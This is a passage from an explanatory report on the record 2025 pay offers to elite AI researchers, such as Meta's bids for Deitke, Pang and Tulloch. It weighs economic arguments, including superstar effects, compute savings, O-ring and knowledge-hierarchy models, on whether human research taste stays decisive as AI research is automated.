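# Whether elite AI researchers stay decisive as AI research is automated

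## What AI researchers do and what firms paid for them in 2025

AI researchers invent, train and test new AI models. A few companies do most of this work at the highest level, and in 2025 they began competing for individual researchers with sums that the technology industry had normally paid for whole companies. The press reported several pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Meanwhile, these companies were building AI systems that they expected to take over a growing share of the research.

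In 2025 Meta worked on automating parts of AI research while bidding heavily for AI researchers. In April its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, that Meta was building a coding agent and an AI research agent to advance Llama, its family of language models. An agent is an AI system that takes a goal and works through many steps toward it. Zuckerberg guessed that AI would write most of the code for this work within 12 to 18 months. On 30 July he published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, which mentioned "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". Two days later *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* (Jin and Hagey, 2025), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that he had offered one researcher as much as $1.5 billion.

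In 2025, some AI firms signed researchers for four or six years, at record pay, to do a job the firms plan to automate. A researcher is decisive, in this report's sense, if their absence would noticeably change how fast, or in what direction, a laboratory progresses. By paying this much, firms seem to be betting that a few researchers are decisive, though their automation plans suggest they expect this to end soon.

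### The work of a frontier laboratory

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains AI models at or near the state of the art. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were the obvious examples in 2025, and Meta was spending heavily to catch up.

AI researchers start by choosing a problem, such as models losing track of long tasks. They then design an experiment that changes the training data, the training method or the structure of the model, with a comparison to show whether the change helped. They write the code and run it on a large number of chips. The results are hard to interpret because a gain may come from luck or a flaw in the test, or may vanish when the model gets bigger. Fortune (2025) described top AI scientists as the people who oversee the training of large general-purpose models, fine-tune them (adjust them with further, narrower training) and make them easier for developers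 to build into products. Chinese researchers call the accumulated know-how a "recipe". It covers the size of the model, the mix of data, the course of training and a stock of tricks, according to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an account of the Chinese hiring market from September 2026.

All of this requires compute, the computing capacity used for experiments and training. 华尔街见闻 put the compute cost of one complete experiment on a large model at tens of millions of yuan, and sometimes more than 100 million. A laboratory can therefore afford only a limited number of these experiments, which makes compute a bottleneck that limits the pace of the whole process.

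Zuckerberg told Patel that some years earlier, a team in Meta's advertising business had tried to automate experiments on how the company ranks ads. The system reviewed past experiments and proposed new ones. But the human staff already had more good ideas than Meta could test, since each test needed compute and hundreds of thousands or millions of users. Extra ideas were useful only if they were better than the ones already at the front of the queue.

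The same arithmetic applies to model research. Suppose a laboratory has fifty proposals for large experiments and enough compute for ten. It benefits from someone who can tell which ten to run, while a fifty-first proposal helps only if it belongs among those ten. This skill is called research taste, and it includes choosing problems, designing experiments and judging what results mean. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) mentions an extreme form, the "yolo run", in which a researcher relies on intuition to make many ambitious changes to a model at once, where most people would have to test them one at a time.

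In automated AI research, AI systems do some or all of the work that human researchers used to do. Under partial automation, an AI system might write the code, run the tests and fix the errors while people still choose the problem and interpret the results. People may then matter more, because the steps left to them limit how fast the research goes. Under full automation, AI systems do every step. Patel told Zuckerberg that many laboratories accept the argument that millions of copies of an AI engineer could repeat the whole improvement from Llama 1 to Llama 4 in weeks or months. If those copies then design and build their own more capable successors, the process is called recursive self-improvement.

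Zuckerberg called this argument "pretty compelling" but doubted the speed. Data centres, chips and power supplies take time to build, and removing one bottleneck exposes another. Asked in effect when people would drop out of the process, he wondered whether in five or ten years no group of people would be able to produce a hypothesis as good as an AI system's, and said "I don't know, maybe." This offhand remark should not carry much weight. Still, a four-year contract signed in the summer of 2025 ends in 2029, before even the five-year date. A firm with Zuckerberg's stated expectations could therefore hire expensive researchers while building AI systems to replace them, without contradicting itself.

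### The bidding

Meta's Llama 4 models met a lukewarm reception in the spring of 2025, and the company was losing researchers to OpenAI and Anthropic (Lutz, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*). In June, Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Reportedly Offering Up to Nine-Figure Pay for Researchers* described plans for a new team of 50 people to pursue superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, with offers of seven to nine figures. Zuckerberg kept a list of names and recruited in person, inviting candidates to his houses in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe. Around the start of July he presented the new team, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that his internal memo named eleven new hires besides the two leaders, Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software site GitHub.

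In this report, "elite researchers" are the few hundred people whom frontier laboratories compete hardest to hire. That number is rough. A Chinese headhunter cited in the 华尔街见闻 article said that about 200 people in China could lead the large-scale first stage of training a model.

Almost every figure for what Meta paid comes from journalists' unnamed sources. The contracts are private, and Meta disputed several of the numbers. The most quoted general figure, from Wired, is up to $300 million over four years. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta spokesman Andy Stone called such statements false and said that others had "misrepresented" the company's packages "all over the place". The article counts at least 16 scientists and engineers whom Meta hired from rivals, ten of them from OpenAI, and reports that none of them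 was offered $300 million. If the figure is right at all, it applies only to the very top of the range.

Three individual cases are better documented, though still by the press alone.

Ruoming Pang ran the Apple team that built the company's AI models. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Meta had hired him with a package of more than $200 million over several years. Apple did not try to match the offer because it far exceeded what Apple paid any leader except its chief executive, Tim Cook, according to the Bloomberg story carried by The Japan Times.

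According to a New York Times account that Asianet Newsable summarised in August, 24-year-old Matt Deitke turned down a first offer of $125 million. He accepted after Zuckerberg met him and doubled the offer to about $250 million over four years, of which as much as $100 million might be paid in the first year.

Meta's offer to Andrew Tulloch made headlines. Tulloch had spent 11 years at Meta, left for OpenAI in 2023 and then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Jin and Hagey reported that Zuckerberg first offered to buy the start-up, but Murati declined. He then approached more than a dozen of her roughly 50 employees. Tulloch was his chief target, and the package he was offered could have been worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, given top bonuses and extraordinary growth in Meta's share price. Tulloch declined,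 and at that point none of his colleagues had left either. Stone called the description of the offer "inaccurate and ridiculous" but did not give a different figure. He said that the value of any package depended on a rising share price, and denied that Meta wanted to buy Thinking Machines.

A few months later Tulloch changed his mind. A Thinking Machines spokesperson confirmed to the Wall Street Journal that he was leaving for "personal reasons", Reuters reported. The terms on which he joined Meta were still undisclosed when he left the company again in September 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). He had delayed that departure until Meta launched its Muse models, according to Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026).

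The $1.5 billion was the most Meta's bid could have been worth if things went very well. Its size is disputed, and nobody is known to have been paid it. By the end of 2025, another DeepLearning.AI article, *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, was describing a package that "included bonuses worth $1.5 billion", which omits the conditions and turns the best-case value of the whole deal into a bonus on top of it. If the original report is roughly right, it shows what Meta was willing to risk on one person under favourable conditions, but it does not give a market price.

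### What Altman claimed and what Meta denied

The $100 million figure comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In mid-June 2025 he said on his brother's podcast that Meta had been making "giant offers to a lot of people on our team", with signing bonuses of $100 million and more than that in annual pay. He said nobody important had accepted.

Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, responded at a company meeting later that month. He told employees that Altman was "just being dishonest", according to remarks from The Verge reproduced in Digitpatrox's *Meta says it’s winning the talent war with OpenAI*. Bosworth said the large offers were for a very small number of people in very senior leadership roles, and that Altman had helped create that small market by making counter-offers. According to Wired's account, summarised in *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, Bosworth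 said $100 million was the total compensation in some offers, not a signing bonus. Wired also reported, without naming a source, that $100 million was the first-year total for some larger deals.

These accounts differ less than the word "dishonest" suggests. Bosworth did not deny that a few people had received offers of around $100 million. He and Altman disagreed about how many people had, and whether the money came up front. Both men also had an audience to consider. Altman gained from making his staff look loyal despite huge offers. Bosworth was speaking to Meta employees, most of whom had presumably received no such offer.

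Eight OpenAI researchers had joined Meta's new team by the end of June (Shibu, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg Reportedly Made One Person a $1.5 Billion Job Offer*), which undercut Altman's boast. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote to staff that it felt as if someone had broken into his home and stolen something, and promised that the company was "recalibrating" pay. Altman then made the weaker claim that Meta had failed to get its first choices and "had to go quite far down their list". OpenAI later gave new employees their shares sooner and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million (*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*), about a thousandth of the reported maximum of Meta's offer to Tulloch.

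By August, Jin and Hagey reported, Meta had contacted more than 100 OpenAI employees and hired at least ten. Those who stayed gave several reasons. They thought OpenAI was closest to artificial general intelligence (a system smarter than a human at most tasks), they preferred a smaller company, and they did not want their work to end up in a product funded by advertising. Meta had less success at Anthropic, where it had hired at least two people, both of whom had worked at Meta before. All seven of Anthropic's founders were still there at that date. Being contacted did not necessarily mean receiving an offer, so these numbers can't show how often researchers refused. They do suggest that researchers considered who would build the most important systems, and where, as well as the pay. This makes it harder to infer a researcher's worth from the winning bid, because a laboratory that people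 dislike has to pay more for the same person.

### Buying a company to get its staff

Some of the largest sums of the period went to companies through acqui-hires, which are deals made mainly to obtain a company's staff, sometimes without buying the company. AI firms use versions that work roughly as follows.

A large firm that wants a start-up's founders and a few of its researchers can get them without buying the whole start-up. Buying it would also bring products, customers and employees that the firm may not want, and a full takeover of any size invites scrutiny from competition authorities. Instead, the firm pays the start-up for a licence to its technology or for a minority stake, which is too small to give control. The licence is usually nonexclusive, so the start-up can license the same technology to others. The founders and the chosen researchers then resign and join the large firm,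 on pay that they negotiate separately. The start-up carries on with its remaining staff, its technology and whatever part of the money it keeps.

Payouts to investors and the remaining employees depend on details that outsiders seldom see. The licence fee goes to the company, and investors get a share only if the board pays it out. Employees who stay benefit to the extent that they already own shares and the board includes them in the payout. In an ordinary takeover, the buyer pays shareholders directly, and some employment contracts give employees unearned shares early if the company is sold. A licence doesn't change who owns the company, so it may not trigger these clauses, and employees can lose their founders without getting the money a sale would have brought.

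In an invented example, a start-up receives a licence fee of $1 billion and ten of its people leave for the buyer. The board keeps $200 million to run the business and distributes the other $800 million to shareholders. Investors own half the shares and receive $400 million, the founders own 30 percent and receive $240 million, and other employees own the remaining 20 percent and receive $160 million. Dividing the $1 billion by the ten people who left gives $100 million each, which is not what any of them was paid.

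The forerunner was Google's 2024 agreement with the chatbot company Character.AI. Google paid $2.7 billion, received a nonexclusive licence, and hired the co-founders, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who had been an early Google employee. In July 2025 Google made a similar deal with Windsurf, a start-up that made AI tools for programmers. Shibu gives the price as $2.4 billion, again with a nonexclusive licence. Google DeepMind hired only Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and a select group of researchers.

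In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models, and Wang left Scale to become Meta's chief AI officer. The payment bought Meta nearly half of a company that the deal valued at about $29 billion, so the full sum was not the price of hiring Wang, though commentators often treated it that way. The cost of hiring Wang and the colleagues who came with him was the amount Meta paid above what the shares were worth without them. Nobody outside the deal can observe that amount, which could be anything from a modest premium to most of the $14.3 billion.

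Meta also agreed to acquire NFDG, the venture capital firm that Friedman ran with Daniel Gross, before it hired them. Gross had been chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who had refused to sell it to Zuckerberg earlier in the year. Meta likewise failed to acquire Thinking Machines and later hired one of its leading people.

### Why a headline total is not a year's pay

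Pay packages at Meta's new laboratory usually included a base salary, a signing bonus and Meta shares, with the shares as the largest part, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in 9to5Mac's *Meta offered Apple’s head of foundation models more than $200M*. The signing bonus could be higher for recruits who had to give up valuable shares in a start-up, so some of the money only replaced what they were leaving behind.

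The shares vest, meaning that they become the employee's property in instalments, usually over four years. Anyone who leaves early forfeits any unvested shares. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reported that Meta's grants might take longer to vest and might also depend on performance. According to TipRanks' summary of the Bloomberg story, much of the money in these packages depended on performance targets and years of service.

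As an illustration, again with invented numbers, a researcher signs for "$200 million over four years". The package is $1 million a year in salary, a $20 million signing bonus and shares worth $176 million on the day of signing, a quarter of which vest at the end of each year. If the share price stays flat, a researcher who leaves after one year has received $65 million and forfeits $132 million in shares. If the share price halves soon after signing and stays there, the four-year total is $112 million, and if it doubles, the total is $376 million. A journalist whose source describes the best case could accurately write "up to $376 million" about the same contract.

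Meta's awards to its own senior executives, whose terms are public, show how much a package's value can depend on the share price. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Meta’s New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance* (2026), Bosworth and two colleagues each received 79,324 restricted stock units, which turn into shares as they vest, and 653,865 options. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, and it is worthless if the market price stays below that. The fixed prices ran from $1,116.08 to $3,727.12. With Meta's shares at the top price, each executive's award would be worth about $921 million. At $1,116.08, the options would be worth nothing and the stock units about $89 million, less than a tenth as much. Researchers' contracts may be quite different, but Stone was pointing to this kind of gap when he insisted that any package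 depended on a rising share price.

The sources disagree about how much of the researchers' money came early. Lutz wrote in Fortune that the stock grants often vested immediately, in an article drafted with generative AI and checked by an editor. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* also mentioned cash-like pay that sometimes far exceeded the slow-vesting options offered elsewhere. Bloomberg's sources, however, stressed years of service. Perhaps terms differed between recruits; Deitke's reported package was heavily weighted to the first year. The timing matters because a firm that expected researchers to stay valuable for a decade would want to tie them down for a long time, while a firm in a hurry might pay most of the money at the start. The public record is too thin to show which pattern was typical.

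### The pay ladder

These offers were unusual compared with ordinary pay in the field. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, roughly estimated that postdoctoral researchers, who hold temporary university posts after a doctorate, earned around $50,000 a year. Tenure-track professors earned more than postdocs but less than company researchers. Most researchers at frontier laboratories earned about $1 million, and the superstars earned more than $30 million. Meta's ordinary pay scale was lower than its reputation suggests, at $305,000 to $581,000 a year for research scientists, according to Lutz.

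| Group or case | Pay per year | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral researcher | about $50,000 | Epoch AI estimate |
| Research scientist at Meta | $305,000 to $581,000 | Lutz |
| Typical researcher at a frontier laboratory | about $1 million | Epoch AI estimate |
| Superstar researcher | more than $30 million | Epoch AI estimate from news reports |
| Matt Deitke's reported package | $62.5 million on average | $250 million divided by four years |
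| Andrew Tulloch's reported offer | at most $250 million on average | $1.5 billion divided by six years; refused, and disputed by Meta |

In a pay table like this, the higher figures are weaker evidence than the lower ones. Epoch AI took its superstar figure from news reports, so it cannot independently confirm them. The last two rows assume that every condition in the contract is met. Still, even the superstar estimate is about 600 times a postdoc's pay and about 30 times that of a typical colleague in the same laboratory. The difference in ability need not be as large, since small differences in ability can produce very large differences in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market.

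Top pay was also much lower in the recent past. In February 2016 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, tried to hire the same Andrew Tulloch. Brockman wrote to Elon Musk that Tulloch was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook and was worried about the pay cut, as Jin and Hagey recount. OpenAI was then offering new recruits a salary of $175,000 and an annual bonus of $125,000. Tulloch stayed at Facebook. (The email also casts doubt on the claim in *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* that the highest pay in the field in 2017 was $500,000.) The most a company was reportedly willing to pay Tulloch rose about three hundredfold between Brockman's attempt to hire him and Zuckerberg's.

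Meta's statements to investors provide evidence that does not depend on leaks. With its results for the second quarter of 2025, the company said infrastructure would be the largest driver of its expenses in 2026, followed by employee compensation as it added technical talent, according to AdNews' *Mark Zuckerberg reports ‘glimpses’ of AI systems improving themselves* (2025). Meta expected to spend $66 billion to $72 billion on capital projects in 2025. A pay package of $300 million over four years averages $75 million a year, or roughly a tenth of one percent of that spending.

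People explain these prices in three ways. The first is that the firms were paying for scarce human judgment, which becomes more valuable as AI systems take over the rest of the research. The second is that they were paying for researchers' work during the last few years in which humans can still win a lead before automation makes them dispensable. The third is that the prices resulted from rivalry, trade secrets, pay terms tied to share prices and the firms' great wealth, so they are weak evidence of how much any individual's talent matters.

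## The view that scarce human judgment becomes more valuable

If the firms were paying for research taste, automation need not threaten the researchers they hired and could make them even richer. AI systems that write code and run tests cheaply give a laboratory many more experiments to choose from but no extra chips to run them on, so people who choose well become more important. Economists had developed most of this argument long before the current AI laboratories existed, and it is stronger than the size of the pay packages makes it sound. But it depends on AI systems not acquiring research taste themselves, and firms that want to automate research are trying to build systems that have it.

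### How a small edge earns enormous pay

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen tried to explain why a few performers earn so much more than others who are almost as good. He thought the stars were more talented, but that the differences in success were far greater than the differences in talent (as summarised in Adler's *Stardom and Talent*, 2005). This superstar effect needs two conditions.

One condition is wide reach. A film can reach another million viewers at almost no extra cost, while a plumber can fix only one sink at a time. In American pay data cited by Epoch AI, an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, but for truck drivers the ratio is only 1.4. The other condition is that quantity cannot replace quality. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, and two slightly slower runners together could not have replaced him. Two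 average removal men, however, can carry as much furniture as one very strong one, so the strong one doesn't earn exceptionally high pay.

In May 2026 Epoch AI argued that AI researchers meet both conditions. ChatGPT has almost a billion users, who all use the same few models, so one person's improvement can reach all of them at once. If that improvement makes the product worth ten cents more a year to each user (an invented figure), the total gain is about $100 million a year.

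Epoch AI supported the second condition by pointing to the shortage of compute. Its example is a laboratory with enough compute to run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of the ten, and a "merely very good" researcher gets them from two. Hiring another very good researcher doesn't help much, because that person ends up with the same two insights. To get the third, the laboratory needs someone with better taste.

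This example works only if the very good researchers' insights overlap almost completely. If the second one learned from two different experiments, the pair would have four insights and would beat the superstar. Real researchers have different training and hunches, so the overlap is probably partial, and Epoch AI acknowledges in a note that researchers have some diversity. The superstar's three insights against two are also a 50% lead, though Epoch AI calls the edge tiny, and a laboratory would surely notice if it lost that researcher.

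The value of a superstar also depends on how many others there are. Epoch AI describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which the value of each additional researcher of the same quality drops exponentially, because researchers working independently use up the ideas that people of their ability can find. A laboratory might pay a great deal to keep its only superstar but much less to hire a fifth.

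Epoch AI also warned that a hundredfold gap in pay need not mean a hundredfold gap in ability. The distinction matters for forecasts of recursive self-improvement. If ability really differed a hundredfold, AI systems that matched the best researchers might speed up progress far more than systems that matched average ones. If most of the pay gap comes from the superstar effect, the two kinds of system would differ much less. (Epoch AI doubts that many people who expect very rapid progress rest their case on this point.)

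By the same reasoning, high pay doesn't prove that elite researchers are decisive. A firm with a billion users might rationally pay a nine-figure sum to someone who makes its model 1% better, even if it would progress almost as fast without them.

### What good choices are worth in compute

A firm can also value research taste by how much compute it saves. Suppose a laboratory spends $5 billion a year on experiments, and one person's choices raise the useful results per dollar by 2%. Without that person, the laboratory would have to buy about 2% more compute to get the same results, which would cost $100 million a year.

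A $5 billion compute budget for research and development is realistic. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about that much in 2024. Only about $500 million of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. So most of OpenAI's research compute that year went to work where choosing well saves money.

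The 2% figure is invented. The calculation compares the researcher with the next-best person the laboratory could hire, so the laboratory gains less if that person is nearly as good. It also assumes that the researcher influences the whole budget. Someone who directs a tenth of the experiments would have to raise their yield by 20% to be worth the same $100 million. Finally, it assumes that results grow in proportion to compute, which probably overstates the returns to compute. If a laboratory needs four times as much compute to get twice the results, matching a 2% gain in yield takes about 4% more compute, or roughly $200 million. Diminishing returns to compute therefore make good judgment more valuable, at least while the laboratory still thinks extra compute is worth buying.

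Whatever the right percentage is, the sum grows with the budget. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's research and development compute was projected to reach about $9 billion in 2025, and 2% of that would be $180 million. Greg Brockman has since testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute for all purposes in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Denain and Wu put a year's research compute at MiniMax, a smaller Chinese company, at $141 million, and 2% of that is less than $3 million. A researcher with the same skill would therefore be worth far more to OpenAI, which may partly explain why only a few companies make offers of this size.

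Mark Zuckerberg made a version of this argument in July 2025, when he said that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute should do whatever it takes to get the top 50 to 70 researchers, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Plan is to 'Deliver Personal Superintelligence to Everyone'*. The argument works only if those researchers improve how the company uses its compute, because a salary can be tiny next to the compute bill and still be wasted. How much researchers differ in this respect is an empirical question, and pay is a poor guide to the answer.

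### The last five units of work

The compute argument would hold even if AI systems did no research, but automation adds another reason to value the people who remain. Suppose people do all 100 units of work in a research project, and AI systems then make 95 of those units 100 times faster. Those 95 now take 0.95 units of time, the other five still take five, and the project takes 5.95.

Someone who can save one of the five units would have shortened the project by 1% before automation. Afterwards they shorten it by about 17%, because the whole project now takes only 5.95 units, though their skill and the time they save are unchanged. If a unit is a day, their help raised the laboratory's output from 3.65 to 3.69 projects a year before automation, and raises it from 61 to 74 afterwards.

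The effect gets stronger as AI systems take over more of the work, until there is nothing left to take over.

| Units still done by people (illustration) | Length of the project | Cut from saving one human unit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1% |
| 5 | 5.95 | 17% |
| 2 | 2.98 | 34% |
| 1 | 1.99 | 50% |
| 0 | 1.00 | none |

In the last row, the exceptional person's speed is no longer an advantage, because AI systems finish the whole project in one unit of time. If the laboratory kept its people on the original five units at their old speed, the project would take almost six times as long. With the exceptional person, who finishes those five units in four, it would still take about five times as long. The laboratory would have reason to hire that person only if their work were better than the AI system's.

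The value of good judgment depends on what the last five units consist of. If they are all judgment, a person with good judgment can shorten them. But if four of them are hours that experiments spend running on chips, quick thinking won't shorten those hours. The valuable person is then the one who can design an experiment that needs less compute, so the argument about yield applies again.

### Weak links and hierarchies

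This arithmetic counts only the amount of research work, but every stage also has to be done well. A brilliant hypothesis is worth little if the code that tests it has a bug. The economist Michael Kremer modeled this kind of production in 1993 and called it the O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies the qualities of the tasks together, so one badly done task reduces the value of all the others. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas compares such jobs to a drummer's, where being on the beat most of the time isn't enough.

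In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) used this model to study what happens when machines take over some of a worker's tasks. The worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over a task, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining ones and does them better.

For illustration, suppose a piece of research has five stages, each done at a quality of 0.9 out of 1, and its total quality is the product of the five, or 0.59. AI systems then take over three stages at a quality of 0.99, and the researcher, with more time for the other two, raises those to 0.95. The total is now 0.88. Any further improvement in one of the human stages also raises the total by about 40% more than before, because the product of the other four stages has risen from 0.66 to 0.92.

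Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' income, because the remaining bottleneck tasks become more valuable. They also think the usual indices of a job's exposure to AI, which add up its tasks one by one, overstate how many workers will be displaced when those tasks depend on each other.

In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an optimistic version of the same idea, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, then "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans accepts in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that this can happen, but points out that an employer might need fewer people. He also cites work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who ask whether automation removes the expert or the inexpert part of an occupation. If software takes over routine bookkeeping, an accounting clerk is left with the difficult cases, so fewer people qualify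 for the job and wages can rise. If it takes over the difficult part, more people can do what remains, and wages can fall. This test seems about right for AI researchers. Automating code and debugging should help the people with taste, whereas automating the choice of experiments should hurt them, even if much of their other work remains.

While the O-ring model describes one worker doing several tasks, Luis Garicano's theory of knowledge hierarchies (2000) describes who helps whom inside a firm. Junior people attempt problems first and pass on the ones they can't solve, so the most knowledgeable people spend their time on exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI agents to firms like this. When the agents can work on their own, the most knowledgeable people gain, because each of them can support a large team of cheap agents.

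The gain follows from a formula for the expert's earnings. Suppose an AI agent can solve a share *a* of the problems it meets, and a human expert can solve a larger share *z*. The agent asks for help with the remaining 1 − *a*, and each request takes a fraction *h* of the expert's time, so one expert can support 1/(*h*(1 − *a*)) agents. With this help, each agent solves a share *z* of its problems. The firm pays *a* to rent each agent, since that is what the agent could produce alone. The expert receives the remaining *z* − *a* per agent, for total earnings of (*z* − *a*)/(*h*(1 − *a*)).

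For example, suppose each request takes half a unit of time, knowledge is spread evenly across the population, and an expert can solve 99% of problems. Before AI arrives, the expert earns about 1.5 units of output. The expert earns 1.97 with agents that solve 42.5% of problems, 1.87 with agents that solve 85%, and 1.6 with agents that solve 95%, which is still more than before AI. The best humans lose when AI matches them. Here, once the agents also solve 99%, the expert earns 0.99, the same as the rent of an agent. Ide and Talamàs prove that some people at the very top gain from any AI that falls short of perfect knowledge, provided that helping doesn't take too much time.

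Epoch AI expects something like the early part of this scenario. It thinks that as research turns into "managing an army of Claudes" (Anthropic's AI models), people with deep research intuition and years of management experience will become more productive and better paid. It suggests that paying them $100 million a year might not be enough.

Combining these arguments is complicated because Epoch AI's case depends on scarce compute, whereas Ide and Talamàs assume that compute is abundant and human time limits production. Both assumptions could hold for different uses of compute. The compute in Ide and Talamàs's model runs finished AI agents, and a laboratory might have enough chips for plenty of agents but too few for big training experiments. Laboratories use chips for both purposes, however. If running a thousand agents for one expert takes chips away from experiments, the model's assumption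 of abundant compute no longer holds.

### Better AI can still leave people better off

*The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) shows that human judgment doesn't always lose value when AI gets better at the things people are good at. In the paper's main case, an AI system attempts each problem first and passes the ones it can't solve to a person, who may also fail. Nobody can tell in advance which problems are hopeless, so people waste time on them.

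In an invented example, an AI system solves 60 problems out of 100 and leaves the other 40 to a person. The person can solve ten of these, so their attempts succeed 25% of the time. The AI system then improves and solves fifteen more, including three that the person could have solved. The person can solve seven of the remaining 25, or 28%. Fewer problems need a human, but an hour of human time is worth more. If the fifteen had included six that the person could have solved, the success rate would have dropped to 16%.

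In a laboratory, the AI system could be one that discards hopeless research ideas before a senior researcher looks at them. But Ide and Talamàs get the favourable result only if the person and the AI system cannot fully combine their partial knowledge. If they can, the person was already solving every problem that the improved AI system now solves alone, so the improvement only takes work away from the person. Further AI progress may therefore hurt researchers who work very closely with their AI systems.

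### What happens if AI systems acquire taste

In all of these models, people gain because they can do something that AI systems can't. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) follows wages across an economy as machines take over a growing share of tasks. At first almost all the benefit goes to labour. Then total wages reach a ceiling and start to fall, while output keeps rising and the owners of capital take more of it. The change can be quick once automation passes a threshold. A researcher whose pay has risen for years therefore can't conclude that it will keep rising.

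The fall could stop short of a collapse. In the main example of *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), losing the last tasks that only humans can do pushes labour income towards zero. Technology that makes the remaining human work more productive pushes it up, and changes in the rest of production can too. Labour income collapses only if the first effect outpaces the others. Whether that happens inside an AI laboratory probably depends on how quickly the last human tasks disappear and whether new ones appear in the meantime.

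The superstar effect would survive automation. An AI system with slightly better taste than its rivals could reach a huge market, and a firm could run as many copies as its compute allowed. But the reward would go to the firm that owned the system. A human researcher with the same taste would be competing with those copies, and quantity could then replace quality after all. Direct tests of AI systems' judgment can show whether they have reached this point, but studies of ordinary workers give some indirect evidence on who gains when AI is introduced.

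### Whether AI widens or narrows the gap between workers

Most of the experiments so far have found that AI narrows the gap between less-skilled and more-skilled people. Ide and Talamàs summarise several in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that a conversational assistant made less-skilled customer support agents at a large American company significantly more productive but hardly helped experienced ones. Andrew Caplin and colleagues asked people to judge whether faces in photographs looked older than 21, and AI assistance was more useful to those who were worse at the task.

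These results seem to count against the view that AI makes exceptional judgment more valuable. If an assistant can bring weak workers close to strong ones, it is supplying the scarce quality. But Ide and Talamàs note that the experiments tested AI that gives advice, which their model predicts will narrow the gap between workers. They expect the best people to gain most from AI that does the work itself, and they cite Berger and colleagues' study of job advertisements as evidence. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, postings for white-collar jobs that required little knowledge fell sharply, while postings for executives and other high-knowledge roles rose. This fits their theory, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment because interest rates were rising at the same time and many firms had their own reasons to stop hiring juniors.

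The answer may also change as AI improves. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, find that in many of the cases they study, better automation first reduces inequality and then increases it. They also warn against generalising from experiments inside a single firm, because firms don't hire at random. A frontier laboratory, for instance, might hire a mediocre programmer only if they have superb judgment. Automating programming there would then help the people with the best judgment, even if programming skill and judgment go together in the wider population.

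A 2025 study by Merali bears more directly on whether people still add anything. As Ide and Talamàs describe it, more than 500 professionals did management, consulting and data-analysis tasks, each with one of thirteen AI models. Larger models did better on their own, but people working with them did not do much better than people working with smaller ones, so adding a human helped less as models got larger. Ide and Talamàs reply that the average gain from adding a human doesn't measure what human time is worth when people see only the problems that AI has failed to solve. That is a fair point about measurement, but it doesn't show that the professionals' time had become more valuable.

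The best-known finding in favour of the scarce-judgment view came from Aidan Toner-Rodgers's 2024 paper, which reported that the top materials scientists gained most from an AI tool because they were better at judging its suggestions. MIT, where he was a doctoral student, disowned the paper in 2025, so it cannot count as evidence. The remaining experiments are about call centres, photographs and ordinary office work, where people seldom choose between experiments that cost millions of dollars each.

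## The view that firms are paying for the last years before automation

A firm can agree that scarce judgment gains value while AI systems take over the rest of the research, and still expect this to last only a few years. It would then bid very high for researchers today and hardly at all in 2030. The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems will soon do most or all of the work of AI research.
2. The laboratory that is ahead when this happens will keep its lead or widen it.
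3. A researcher who helps a laboratory get there sooner is therefore worth a great deal now.
4. Afterwards the same researcher is worth little, because AI systems do the work.

Few people have explained the pay packages this way. Some commentators mention the race to build artificial general intelligence. Freethink's *Silicon Valley has entered its superstar engineer era* attributes the hiring frenzy to the hope of building it first. Epoch AI argues that laboratories are racing for a prize that might be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, so even a slight improvement in their chances is worth a lot. But it expects superstars' pay to keep growing.

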